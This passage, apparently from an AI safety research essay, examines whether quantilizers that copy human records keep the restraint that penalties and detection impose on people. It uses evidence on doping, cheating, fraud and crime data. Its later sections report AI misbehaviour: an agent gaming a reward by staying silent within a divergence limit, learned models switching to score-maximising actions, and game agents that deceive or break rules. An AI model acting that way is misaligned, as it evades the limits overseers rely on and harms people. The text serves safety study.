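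Both surveys have a more basic limitation for a quantilizer, which is that they estimate how many competitors doped but do not compare medallists with the athletes they beat. An alternative is to compare elite competitors with other athletes. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* cites an anonymous survey of about 3,000 triathletes, which estimated that 13 per cent had used physical doping in the past year. This is below every estimate for the World Championships, but the sports and survey methods differ. Petróczi and colleagues describe a study in which the same participants answered both kinds of survey, and one method gave an estimated doping rate of 12.8 per cent while the other gave 55.4 per cent. The choice of method could easily account for the whole difference between triathletes and elite runners.

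In 2015, the *Sunday Times* and the German broadcaster ARD obtained leaked blood test results that the IAAF, the governing body of athletics, had collected between 2001 and 2012. The leak contained more than 12,000 results for about 5,000 athletes. According to WGBH's *Review of leaked test results shows doping is widespread* (2015), about one athlete in seven had a suspicious result, but these athletes had won a third of the medals at the Olympics and World Championships. At face value, these figures mean that athletes with suspicious results won medals at three times the rate of the others.

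That ratio may be too high, because the two figures cover different groups. DW's *WADA investigates sweeping doping allegations* (2015) specifies that the one-third figure refers to medals in endurance races, while the one-in-seven figure covers all the athletes in the leak. Most of those with abnormal results were endurance runners, so the medallists should be compared with other endurance runners, among whom suspicious results were probably more common than one in seven.

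Repeated testing could also exaggerate the difference. The Christian Science Monitor's *IAAF ready to fight doping charges by media* reports that the two scientists who examined the data called a result abnormal if it had less than one chance in 100 of being natural. If a clean sample has a 1 per cent chance of looking abnormal, a clean athlete has about a 2 per cent chance of at least one false alarm after two samples and nearly a 10 per cent chance after ten. Testing successful athletes more often would therefore produce more abnormal results among medallists even if nobody doped. The IAAF denied that it had failed to pursue an effective testing programme. The leak is still the best evidence here that doping is more common among winners, but it does not show how much more common.

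### The pinball trick

None of these studies involved a quantilizer. Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. The one most like hidden wrongdoing was Video Pinball, where a player can use the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true value was the on-screen score minus a penalty that grew with the time the ball spent there.

The human data consisted of 380 recorded games. To make a quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the highest-scoring fraction q of them. He describes using values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but his chart of results includes 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. At q = 0.1 the network has 38 games to learn from, and at q = 0.01 it has about four.

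In the other two tasks, the proxy score rose as q fell, but in pinball it showed no clear trend. If training on better games did not reliably produce a better score, the agents may not have learned what made those games successful. The quantilizers' poorer results than plain imitation in pinball are therefore weak evidence about whether the best human players did more harm by trapping the ball more often. According to a summary published with the code, mtrazzi's *quantilizers*, the quantilizers beat imitation in every task, but the paper's results contradict this.

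Pinball also differs from cheating and doping because no filter discouraged the players. Nobody fines a player for trapping the ball, and few people would feel guilty about it. A player who never does it may not have discovered the trick or may lack the skill to keep it going. The agent that only maximised the score learned the trick over 50 million frames of practice. Human records can therefore contain little harm because people lack skill, rather than because penalties or conscience restrained them.

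### Where high scorers do less harm

The Chicago schools provide a counterexample if one ranks classes by their previous scores instead of their gains. Jacob and Levitt found that a class one standard deviation below the average was 23 per cent more likely to cheat than an average class. Strong classes had less reason to cheat, because few of their pupils were at risk of repeating a year and their schools were rarely close to probation.

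The effects of the change in policy support this explanation. In classes one standard deviation below average, the threat of probation raised the cheating rate by about 0.43 percentage points, and the new rules on holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65. These increases are large relative to the average rate of 1.1 per cent on a single test. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

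Part of the difference between weak and strong classes could still come from how the researchers detected cheating. A class that did badly one year is more likely to make a large gain the next, because some of its bad result was bad luck, and this would make weak classes look more suspicious. But this would also have happened before 1996, so it does not easily explain why cheating increased afterwards mainly in weak classes.

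The result applies to pupils' scores from the year before. A class that cheats on this year's test moves up this year's ranking, perhaps past honest classes that began ahead of it. A quantilizer that ranked classes by their earlier scores would have less cheating near the top of its ranking, while one that used the newly reported scores could have more.

High scorers also did better in Carey's hopping task, although the failure there was a fall and not a moral wrong. Among 3,835 attempts by human players, those with more forward lean, which the proxy rewarded, also tended to travel further or stay up longer, because leaning is part of hopping well. The quantilizer with q = 0.01, which beat imitation in this task, learned from only about 38 of these attempts. The agent that maximised the proxy leaned too far and fell over. The highest-scoring human attempts were therefore a good guide, even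 though the proxy failed badly beyond the range of what people did.

### What decides the direction

Wrongdoing is commoner at the top than on average when harmful acts reach the top more often than harmless ones do. Let H be the fraction of harmful acts that reach the top and N the fraction of harmless acts that do. Then

odds of harm at the top = odds of harm overall × H/N,

where the odds are the number of harmful acts for each harmless one. In the die-roll experiment, the lower bounds imply 29 lies for every 71 true reports. About 63 per cent of those lies claimed the top payment, compared with 23 per cent of the true reports. H/N is therefore about 2.7, which raises the odds from 0.41 to 1.1 and gives the 52 per cent calculated earlier.

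H depends mainly on whether the harmful act itself raises the score. Lying about a die roll or altering an answer sheet raises it directly. An act that harms someone without raising the score, as when a teacher humiliates a pupil and the class learns no more, is not especially likely to appear among the highest-scoring actions. N depends on how hard it is to reach the top score honestly. A participant rolling a die has a one-in-six chance of doing so, which effort can't improve.

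An invented example separates the two influences. Suppose that 1,000 classes are honest and 50 cheat, so 4.8 per cent of all classes cheat. An honest class has a 5 per cent chance of a top score, and a cheating class has a 30 per cent chance. The top scorers are then 50 honest classes and 15 cheating ones, so 23 per cent of them cheat. If a harder test cuts the honest classes' chance to 1 per cent but leaves the cheating classes' chance at 30 per cent, the top scorers are 10 honest classes and 15 cheating ones. The cheating share rises to 60 per cent, even though no more classes cheat and cheating is no more likely to produce a top score.

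Cheats can also be rarer among the top-scoring classes than among all classes. If only very weak classes cheat, changing a few answers might raise their chance of a top score from zero to 2 per cent. The top group then contains 50 honest classes and one cheat, so cheats make up about 2 per cent of it. Cheating still helps every class that does it, but the classes most tempted to cheat usually start too far behind to reach the top. The Chicago classes that altered their answers and still made only ordinary gains fit this pattern.

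Competition can make it harder to succeed honestly. Only three athletes win medals in a race, so if doped runners take them, clean runners of the same ability drop down the ranking and the record of winners contains fewer honest examples. By contrast, one person's lie about a die roll does not change what anyone else can claim. An agent that ranked training methods by medals would encounter more doping than one that ranked them by improvement in an athlete's own times, if many clean athletes also improved a lot.

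The lost-wallet experiment shows how much depends on whether there is an honest way to score well. Employees were more likely to return wallets that held more money, but they could only gain the money by keeping it. If a quantilizer ranked their actions by how much cash they ended up with, returning a wallet would score zero, and all the top-ranked actions would be instances of keeping the money.

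## Harm that is missing from the record or disguised in it

People who fear a penalty can avoid it by giving up the harmful act or by hiding it. A filter therefore changes what reaches the data as well as what people do. In the 1,000 choices, suppose that an offender can spend 10 units to cut the chance of conviction from one in two to one in ten. If the fine is 10, an open offence costs 5 on average, so hiding it isn't worth the money. People openly commit the 35 harmful acts that gain 6 or more. If the fine is 73, an open offence costs 36.5 on average, but a hidden one costs only 17.3, including the 10 spent on hiding it. People then commit the 23 harmful acts that gain 18 or more, and hide them all. About two are discovered. The higher fine cuts visible offences by more than 90 per cent, but total offences by only a third.

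### Omission and disguise

A hidden offence may be missing from the data (omission) or recorded as something innocent (disguise). These two errors have opposite effects on a quantilizer.

The flat filter leaves four harmful acts among the 1,000, with gains of 37 to 40, so at q = 1% the agent does harm at most 40 per cent of the time. Suppose two of the four are missing from the record. The ten highest-scoring recorded actions then include two harmful acts, and the agent does harm 20 per cent of the time. An auditor who counts the two harmful acts in the record calculates a ceiling of about 20 per cent, which is right for the agent even though the auditor underestimates how much harm people do.

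If those two acts appear as innocent successes instead, the auditor still counts two offences and calculates a ceiling of 20 per cent. But all four offences are now in the top ten, so the agent does harm 40 per cent of the time. The auditor has applied the cost bound to the wrong harm rate. The bound itself still holds, because the true ceiling is 40 per cent.

At q = 10%, the same mistake gives the auditor a ceiling of 2 per cent, but the agent does harm 4 per cent of the time, whichever filter is in force. At q = 1%, the agent's rate of harm exceeds the auditor's ceiling only under the flat filter. The record of a disguised offence shows the gain but not the harm, so an offence near the top of the ranking looks like an excellent result.

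Checking the best results by hand may not help. If the penalty grows with the gain, offenders with the largest gains have the most reason to go to the trouble of hiding what they did. Suppose only those who gained 39 or 40 did so. Two of the five best results in the record would be offences, and an auditor who examined all five would find nothing wrong.

An agent repeats a disguised harm only if the record contains the steps that caused it. In a record of lesson plans and test scores, the lessons of the Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets would appear among the best. An agent that copied those lessons would not alter any answers, but it would teach less well than the scores suggested. A log of a trader's orders is more dangerous because it contains the orders that manipulated the price but not their purpose or their effect on others. A more detailed record can therefore make a disguised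 harm easier to copy but no easier to recognise.

### Frauds that surfaced after Enron

Researchers can estimate how much wrongdoing stays hidden when an outside event suddenly exposes it, as the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American listed companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. These auditors, along with journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices, had good reason to look for old frauds.

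*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If both groups cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed every fraud among them, then dividing the other companies' rate of exposed fraud by the former clients' rate gives the normal chance of detection. For example, if fraud surfaced at 6 per cent of former clients and 2 per cent of other companies, normal scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

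The best estimate from the real data is also that about a third of frauds are detected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the chance of detection gives a true rate of about 10 per cent. For a 0.1-quantilizer that copied these companies' conduct, the detected frauds imply a ceiling of 34 per cent on the chance of fraud, but the corrected rate raises that ceiling to about 100 per cent, which gives no protection.

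Good evidence supports the assumption that both groups cheated equally often. On eight measures, Andersen's clients had looked no more fraudulent than other companies in the three years before the scandal, and the difference in detected fraud disappeared after 2003. Dyck and colleagues also assume that scrutiny exposed every fraud, which they acknowledge is unlikely, so even more fraud may stay hidden than they estimate. Their figures also depend on the definition of fraud. The chance of detection ranges from 29 per cent for frauds that auditors uncovered, of which there were only 21, to 52 per cent for cases that led to action by the securities regulator. The securities fraud cases were allegations that ended in settlements, so no court established intent.

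Hidden frauds may also do less damage than exposed ones. Dyck and colleagues use earlier estimates that a detected fraud destroys 25 per cent of a company's share value and an undetected one 11 per cent. On those figures, detected frauds account for just over half of the total loss, so counting them alone would make the bound on expected cost too low by a factor of about two instead of three. But exposure itself may cause some of the 25 per cent loss, for example by damaging trust. Excluding that part would move the factor back towards three.

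Most of this hidden fraud is disguised in the record, because the study treats fraud mainly as misrepresentation. In one example, prosecutors charged the auction house Sotheby's with fixing prices with its rival Christie's. Shareholders then sued Sotheby's for not disclosing how much of its revenue depended on the arrangement. The revenue was real, so an accountant could have found every figure correct. Failures to disclose other illegal conduct made up 35 per cent of the securities frauds in the researchers' earlier dataset.

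The study doesn't show whether the most profitable frauds are the best hidden. By one measure, frauds at small companies were less likely to be discovered than those at large companies, but two other measures suggested the opposite. Company size is in any case a poor guide to how much a company gained by cheating.

### Crimes that never reach the police

Police records err mainly by omission, since they don't include assaults that nobody reports. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025) draws on a yearly survey of crimes people have suffered, whether or not they told the police. It estimates that there were 23.3 violent victimizations for every 1,000 people aged 12 or older in 2024, and that the police heard about 11.2 of them, or 48 per cent.

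The share of violent crimes that police learn about varies widely by type. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, which draws on a survey of victims, estimates that police learned of 73 per cent of robberies and 69 per cent of aggravated assaults, but only 40 per cent of simple assaults and 24 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. Doubling the number of reported crimes would give roughly the right total for violence as a whole, but less than half the true number of rapes and sexual assaults. The survey probably misses some crimes too, because some victims won't tell an interviewer either.

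A direct comparison with police statistics exaggerates the gap. Watford, in *New federal data reinforces nationwide drop in crime since pandemic peak*, gives a police figure of 370.8 violent offences per 100,000 people in 2024, less than a sixth of the survey's rate. But police statistics usually define violent crime more narrowly. The violent crime figures in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), for example, include murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, but not the simple assaults that the survey also counts. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, recommend using both sources to judge how crime is changing.

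An offence that is missing from one record can be disguised in another. If a blackmail victim never goes to the police, the crime won't be in police files, but the payments will look like income in the blackmailer's bank records. A quantilizer needs records of results to rank actions, and in those records a hidden offence can look like a success.

### People who know they are training an AI

Being recorded can also change what people do. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had participants play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. Another 103 participants were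 not told this.

People training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the other participants did, but rejected fairer offers about as often. Turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents, because the bonus was only 5 per cent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when they knew that only others would face the AI.

The same team later found the effect again in five experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's announcement, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even though they knew that those choices would not train anything. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho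 and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments, which suggest that the rejections are intuitive rather than a calculated attempt to earn more.

These experiments don't separate the effect of being watched from the wish to teach the AI something. Rejecting an unfair offer is also different from choosing not to profit from doing wrong. More broadly, people may display whatever they think the system ought to learn or will reward. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people assessed by an AI presented themselves as more analytical because they believed it valued analytical qualities.

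Some people want to teach an AI to behave badly. Treiman and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter conversations in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people cheated more on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine rather than a person. Automatic recording may therefore restrain people less than a human observer would.

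If people really behave better while being recorded, a quantilizer that copies them faithfully should also do less harm. The record omits or disguises harm only when people hide their misconduct from the recorder.

### Recorded computer work

Many datasets for training AI agents to operate computers come from people who know they are giving a demonstration. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 recorded tasks from students, online workers and annotation companies. Their consent form forbids participants to record private or sensitive information. Recordings stay on participants' computers until they choose to upload them, and they can review the video and every recorded action first. Staff and an AI model then check the recordings and reject any that contain private information.

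These rules protect privacy, but they also let people withhold anything embarrassing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the data are also biased by the absence of people who understand the risks of recording and decline to take part. Still, the demonstrators probably had little to hide, since annotation cost about 90 cents a task and they had little reason to care whether a practice spreadsheet showed a profit.

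Other recent datasets come from settings with equally little temptation. In *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts demonstrated about 10,000 tasks of the kind they would do at work. The recordings total 55 hours, or about 20 seconds per task. *D2E* (2025) contains recordings of people playing computer games. Paid participants and volunteers followed standard prompts, and reviewers removed sensitive information. If such data contain almost no harm, the low rate is probably accurate for these tasks, but it is almost no evidence of what people do when a large gain depends on misconduct.

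Detailed logs do not necessarily reveal disguised harm either. Nayak and colleagues recorded every click and keystroke to the millisecond in a collection of programs that includes an accounting package. If someone typed 4,200 into a ledger for an invoice of 2,400, a log like theirs could show the entry but not that it differed from the invoice.

Recordings of everyday life come closer to ordinary behaviour, since few people could keep up a performance for weeks. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) uses 1.9 million screenshots taken from 20 people's phones over four weeks, covering 1,837 hours of use.

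Workers recorded doing their real jobs have more at stake. In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take some screenshots, to train AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI*). An internal memo described a future in which AI agents do most of the work while employees direct and review them (Platformer, *The week that Meta employees became training data*). A spokesperson said the company would use the recordings only for AI training, not for performance reviews (heise online, *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*).

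Employees under any such scheme may doubt such an assurance. Someone who wanted to falsify a sales figure could agree on it with a colleague over a private phone and type only the number at work. The log would contain the false entry but no evidence that it was false, so an agent could learn to make similar entries.

### Removing harmful content

Dataset builders may also remove harmful material after collecting it. *CUA-Suite* includes a collection of labelled screenshots that *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes in more detail. The collection's makers filtered out potentially harmful content but warn that they cannot guarantee that models trained on the rest will behave appropriately.

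Content filtering helps by deliberately omitting the harm it can recognise. Suppose again that two of the four offences under the flat filter are recognisable and two look innocent. Removing the recognisable ones cuts the agent's harm rate at q = 1% from 40 to about 20 per cent. But an auditor who then searches the data for the same signs of harm will find none and calculate a ceiling of zero. A clean audit after filtering is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the auditor has some other way to detect harm.

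Developers of language models commonly filter text, which carries a further risk because the description of a success and the evidence of its harm are often in different documents. A filter that looks for harmful wording might discard a detailed account of how a company faked its profits but keep the annual report that presents them as a success. If it did this with all four offences, the agent would still do harm 40 per cent of the time, and the auditor's ceiling would again be zero. Removing the annual reports too would protect the agent, but the filter would need a way to link each report to the fraud behind it.

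## Whether an AI that copies human actions keeps the protection

A quantilizer draws its actions from a model trained on records of human actions. It may draw thousands of times, and in situations that the records don't cover. Even if the records are accurate, the filters on human conduct keep harm out of the quantilizer's actions only if the model learns their effect and that effect persists in new situations and over many draws.

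### Restraint without fear

An AI that copies human actions arguably keeps the protection. The threat of prison makes traders manipulate prices less often, which lowers the probability of manipulation in the base distribution. An agent that samples from that distribution will also rarely manipulate prices, even though it can't be imprisoned and has no conscience. The cost bound depends on how often people take each action, not on why they take it. If Byrnes is right that people have an innate reward for approval, that reward affects a quantilizer only through the behavior it has produced in people.

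Selecting the high-scoring actions does not remove this protection, because the quantilizer keeps them in the proportions in which people perform them. But an agent that concluded from the record that traders want profit, and then pursued profit by its own methods, would copy the traders' motive without their restraint.

The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that the objective should account for the mistakes teachers often make themselves. Filters help to meet this condition by keeping harmful acts rare. They may also explain why objectives have gaps, since few people write down rules against what the law and ordinary decency already prevent. The objective then omits the acts that the filters hold back, and the agent depends entirely on the learned probabilities to avoid them.

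### What the model has not ruled out

In the 1,000 choices, human data limit harm to 4 per cent at q = 10%, compared with 40 per cent without the filter. A learned model could fall anywhere between the two. If it gives nine-tenths of its weight to what people do and one-tenth to what they would do without a filter, the agent does harm 7.6 per cent of the time at q = 10%. At q = 1% under the rising filter, the top harm share rises from zero to 6.25 per cent, because the model includes a tenth of the large offences that the filter stops people from committing.

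A short record can't expose such an error. The model gives those large offences a total probability of 0.36 per cent. Even if that figure were right, a record of 100 choices would contain no large offences about 70 per cent of the time.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a capable agent can exploit small probabilities of this kind. They study a close relative of the quantilizer, an agent that learns to earn reward while staying near a base policy, which is a model of how trusted people act. The usual measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

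KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and β(a) is the action's probability under the base policy. The divergence is larger when the agent's actions would make it easier for an observer to tell the two apart.

According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy under a penalty on KL divergence from the base policy multiplies each base probability by the exponential of the action's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A quantilizer instead multiplies each base probability by either 1/q or zero. Neither agent can take an action that has zero probability under the base policy, so the safety of both depends on the probabilities the model assigns to harmful acts.

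A quantilizer is more strictly limited than an agent with a comparable KL limit. Its KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln(1/q), or about 2.3 at q = 0.1. In the stock-market example, where one plan in a thousand causes a crash, a 0.1-quantilizer causes a crash at most 1 per cent of the time, while an agent with a KL limit of 2.3 could cause one about 43 per cent of the time. A quantilizer may therefore be less dangerous than results about KL limits suggest, but errors in the model affect both designs.

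Training penalises a model heavily for giving too little probability to something people do, but only lightly for giving a little probability to something they never do. A good model of people who never commit fraud may therefore still give fraud one chance in a thousand. An agent that copies this model exactly will sometimes commit fraud, so its divergence from the people is infinite even though its divergence from the model is zero.

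The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper shows how such an error arises even in an ideal learner. The learner considers every computer program that might describe how people behave. It gives shorter programs more weight at first, then shifts weight towards those that best predict the record. For any program that predicts human conduct well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the opening of a new exchange, and from then on predicts whatever scores highest on the proxy utility. Both programs fit the record equally well, so the second has less weight only because it is longer. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

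Once an unprecedented event happens, an agent can switch to the score-maximising behaviour with only a small increase in divergence, however safely people have behaved. More data helps only very slowly. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

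How much this matters for a quantilizer depends on the extra length. If it is 20 bits, about a millionth of the learner's probability goes to plans that maximise the score. These plans rank at the top, so a quantilizer with q = 1% that chose a plan for its whole lifetime would pick one about one time in 10,000. If the extra length is 200 bits, the probability the theorem guarantees is far too small to matter. But the theorem gives only a lower limit, and a real model could make much larger errors.

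Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent based on Mixtral, an openly available language model, to play a teacher in a conversation, while an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. The agent earned reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 on the divergence over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student stayed silent too, so the agent repeatedly collected the neutral reward. With a limit of 10, it did this less consistently.

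Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation. After a few empty turns, Mixtral itself is likely to produce more, so further silence adds little to the divergence. A divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to making something 22,000 times as likely, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. The agent had therefore stayed within its limit while moving much further from human behaviour than the limit suggests. Another language model, comparing transcripts, rated the unmodified Mixtral above the agent with a limit of 20 about 89 per cent of the time.

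A silent teacher is very different from a fraud, and the experiment's limits were far looser than those of a quantilizer with q = 10% or 1%. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to test the theorem fully. In particular, the experiment did not test the claim that high-scoring behaviour tends to be simple.

As a solution, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of human behaviour assigns to it, instead of averaging over the accounts. If three accounts put the chance of a manipulation at 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and zero, the model uses zero. The probabilities then total less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true account is among the plausible ones, the model never makes an action more likely than it is among people. A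 quantilizer that multiplied these probabilities by no more than 1/q would keep the bound on expected harm. In theory, the requests for help become rare over time, but Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute the model.

A learned model can also leave out rare human behaviour. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses tests of language models in economic games where, on average, a model's answer was more common among humans than another person's answer was. A program that always gave the most common human answer would score highest on this test. In the 1,000 choices, such a program would always do something ordinary, so a quantilizer would have no harmful acts or honest successes to select. Checking that a model gives typical answers therefore reveals little about the top 1 per cent. The paper also notes that later training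 for honesty and helpfulness can move a model's answers away from human ones.

### Where nobody is watching

A model could predict human behaviour perfectly and still offer little protection, because people's restraint depends on their circumstances. Participants in the mind game lied more when nobody could ever find out, and Danish taxpayers mainly hid income that nobody else reported. A good model learns these differences, so if the agent works where detection is impossible, the model will correctly predict that people would hold back less there.

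Suppose someone checks 900 of the 1,000 choices and nobody checks the other 100, with the same mix of opportunities in both groups. People commit no harmful acts where someone checks, and all four available ones where nobody does. The overall rate of harm is 0.4 per cent, which gives a ceiling of 4 per cent at q = 10%. But an agent that works only where nobody checks draws from the top tenth of the 100 unchecked choices, and four of those ten are harmful, a rate of 40 per cent. The bound still holds, but it has to be calculated from the 4 per cent rate of harm among unchecked choices.

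An AI agent may often be hard to catch and punish, since it can act faster than anyone can check and no court can imprison it. If the model takes this into account, it may predict how people would behave if they were equally hard to catch and punish.

The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a related argument about ability. A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data, as a language model does with text. In the post's example, a designer gives such a model a passage in which a good person is about to describe how they would carry out a task. To get a better plan, the designer can add that the person is extremely capable, or generate many plans and keep the best. Both methods make the imitated agent less like the ordinary people whose conduct made the base distribution trustworthy. The model might imitate a brilliant biologist whose invention also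 makes engineered pandemics more likely. If the designer selects even more strongly, it might imitate a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

Filters add to this concern because capable offenders may be harder to catch. Suppose that 2 per cent of traders are exceptionally able, and that 20 per cent of their plans involve manipulation, compared with 0.1 per cent of other traders' plans. The average rate of manipulation is then about 0.5 per cent, so a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 5 per cent chance of choosing a manipulative plan. If the designer asks for an exceptionally able trader, that ceiling rises to 200 per cent, which provides no protection.

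A designer can use the same technique to get more restraint, for example by asking the model to imitate a scrupulous trader at a firm with strict auditors. However, the model may imitate someone who is not very good but believes they are, a risk the post points out.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because any gain in power brings a loss of safety. Picking the best of 100 plans also takes a hundred times as much computing as generating one. One reply objects that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate people at all, not safer than the model they sample from. That defence seems right, but it means that a quantilizer's safety depends on the safety of that model.

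The guarantee strictly requires only that the average harm be finite, so it can hold even without an upper limit on how much harm one action can do, contrary to another reply. Without that limit, though, even a long harmless record can't show that the average is small, because a single act too rare to appear in the record could do enough harm to make the average large.

### One act at a time

Penalties often depend on a pattern of conduct. New York's rule on diplomatic plates applied only to vehicles with three or more unpaid tickets, and a regulator who ignores one odd trade may investigate several. People who know this may offend once and then stop, but a quantilizer that samples each action independently may keep offending, because its past offences don't affect its next action.

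Suppose that the average trader manipulates a price on one day in 1,000, but never twice in a year of 250 trading days, because a second offence would bring an investigation. A model that learned only the daily rate would manipulate prices at least twice in about 2.6 per cent of years, even without selecting for profit. If manipulation always ranks among the most profitable plans, a 0.1-quantilizer does it on one day in 100, and at least twice in 71 per cent of years. Repeated manipulation might destroy confidence in the market. Human traders would never cause that damage, and the bound on single days does not limit it.

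According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the increases in probability multiply with each choice.

Training can multiply probabilities in a similar way. A reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests feeding a model's output back to it as new training examples, so that its typical performance gradually improves. If the developers kept the better half each time, seven rounds would leave the top 0.8 per cent of the original distribution. Each round selects only mildly, but under the flat filter 40 per cent of the remaining actions would be harmful. The reply's author does not know whether this method would be safer than selecting hard all at once.

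Letting the model see the agent's past actions solves part of the problem. The model can then learn that traders who have manipulated a price once do not do it again, so it gives a second offence zero probability, which the quantilizer cannot increase. But an agent that selects for profit soon builds up a history that few people share. If a person's days are independent, only one ten-day run in ten billion will consist entirely of days in the most profitable tenth. The model then has to predict what people would do next with little or no data from similar histories, and it may make the errors that Cohen and colleagues describe.

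A more thorough solution is to limit how the agent spends its time. Describe the world as a finite set of states, such as "trading honestly" or "manipulating a price", and suppose that each state s carries an unknown penalty that is never negative. Let H(s) be the share of time people spend in that state and A(s) the agent's share, with later times counting for less. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

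expected reward − η × (the largest value of A(s)/H(s) over all states),

where η sets the price of departing from human conduct. The formula uses the largest ratio because, in the worst case, all the harm lies in the state that the agent visits most often relative to people.

If people spend one day in 1,000 manipulating prices, a maximum ratio of ten lets the agent spend one day in 100. If "manipulating for the second time this year" is a separate state, people never enter it, so the ratio is infinite for any policy that might, and the agent avoids that state altogether. When the number of states is finite and the effect of each action in each state is known, computers can efficiently find a policy that stays within the limit.

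The designers must decide which parts of the agent's history to include in the states. Recording which of 250 days involved manipulation would take 2^250 states, while counting those days takes only 251. To use the count, the designers must already suspect that the number of such days matters, which gives up part of the ordinary quantilizer's appeal.

### Agents with a target to meet

Experiments on rule-breaking by AI systems offer some indirect evidence, though none of these systems is a quantilizer. Some learn by trial and error to maximize reward, and others are language models trained on human text and then given further training.

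An early test was MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. Players choose from a menu of actions, and the researchers labelled those that involve deception, theft, killing and other wrongs. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained only for reward were best at reaching their goals but behaved unethically most often. Language models such as GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between success and ethical behaviour.

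*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten of the games. The table gives their violations relative to those of an agent that chooses at random.

| Agent | Game points | Violations (random = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained for reward, with a penalty for predicted harm | 27.7 | 106 |
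| Trained for reward, then corrected when choosing | 15.6 | 100 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 |
| Language model told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 |

The corrected agent gives equal weight to its original preferences and to programs that predict which actions are wrong. These programs recognised about 90 per cent of wrongs on average, but the agent's score fell by nearly half when it used them.

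The agent trained with a penalty kept 93 per cent of the points while avoiding about nine-tenths of the additional violations, so these games must offer many harmless ways to score well. The language model's low violation rate is weak evidence that it inherited human restraint, because the model scored barely higher than random choice. The table also includes no human players, so it can't show whether any of the agents behaved worse than people.

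*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses 40 tasks in which an agent can meet a performance target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each task has one version that orders the agent to achieve the result and another that only states the target. When asked afterwards, models often judged their actions unethical. A model can therefore learn what people condemn without learning to hold back as often as people do, and a quantilizer's protection depends on that frequency.

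Newer models can also deceive without being instructed to. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* placed agents based on GPT-5.4 in a simulated competition for resources, with prompts that did not mention deception. About 29 per cent of messages were deceptive when the agents' goals were compatible, compared with 22 per cent when their goals conflicted. Agents with conflicting goals also communicated less and hoarded resources. These rates are for language models alone, so they do not show whether people would have been more honest.

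*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found, more encouragingly, that reasoning made three families of language models more honest in moral dilemmas, although its labels for honest and deceptive answers apply only to a narrow set of situations. If the finding holds more widely, a model's restraint depends partly on how its designers run it, so two quantilizers that learned from the same human data could do different amounts of harm.

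### The same request to people and machines

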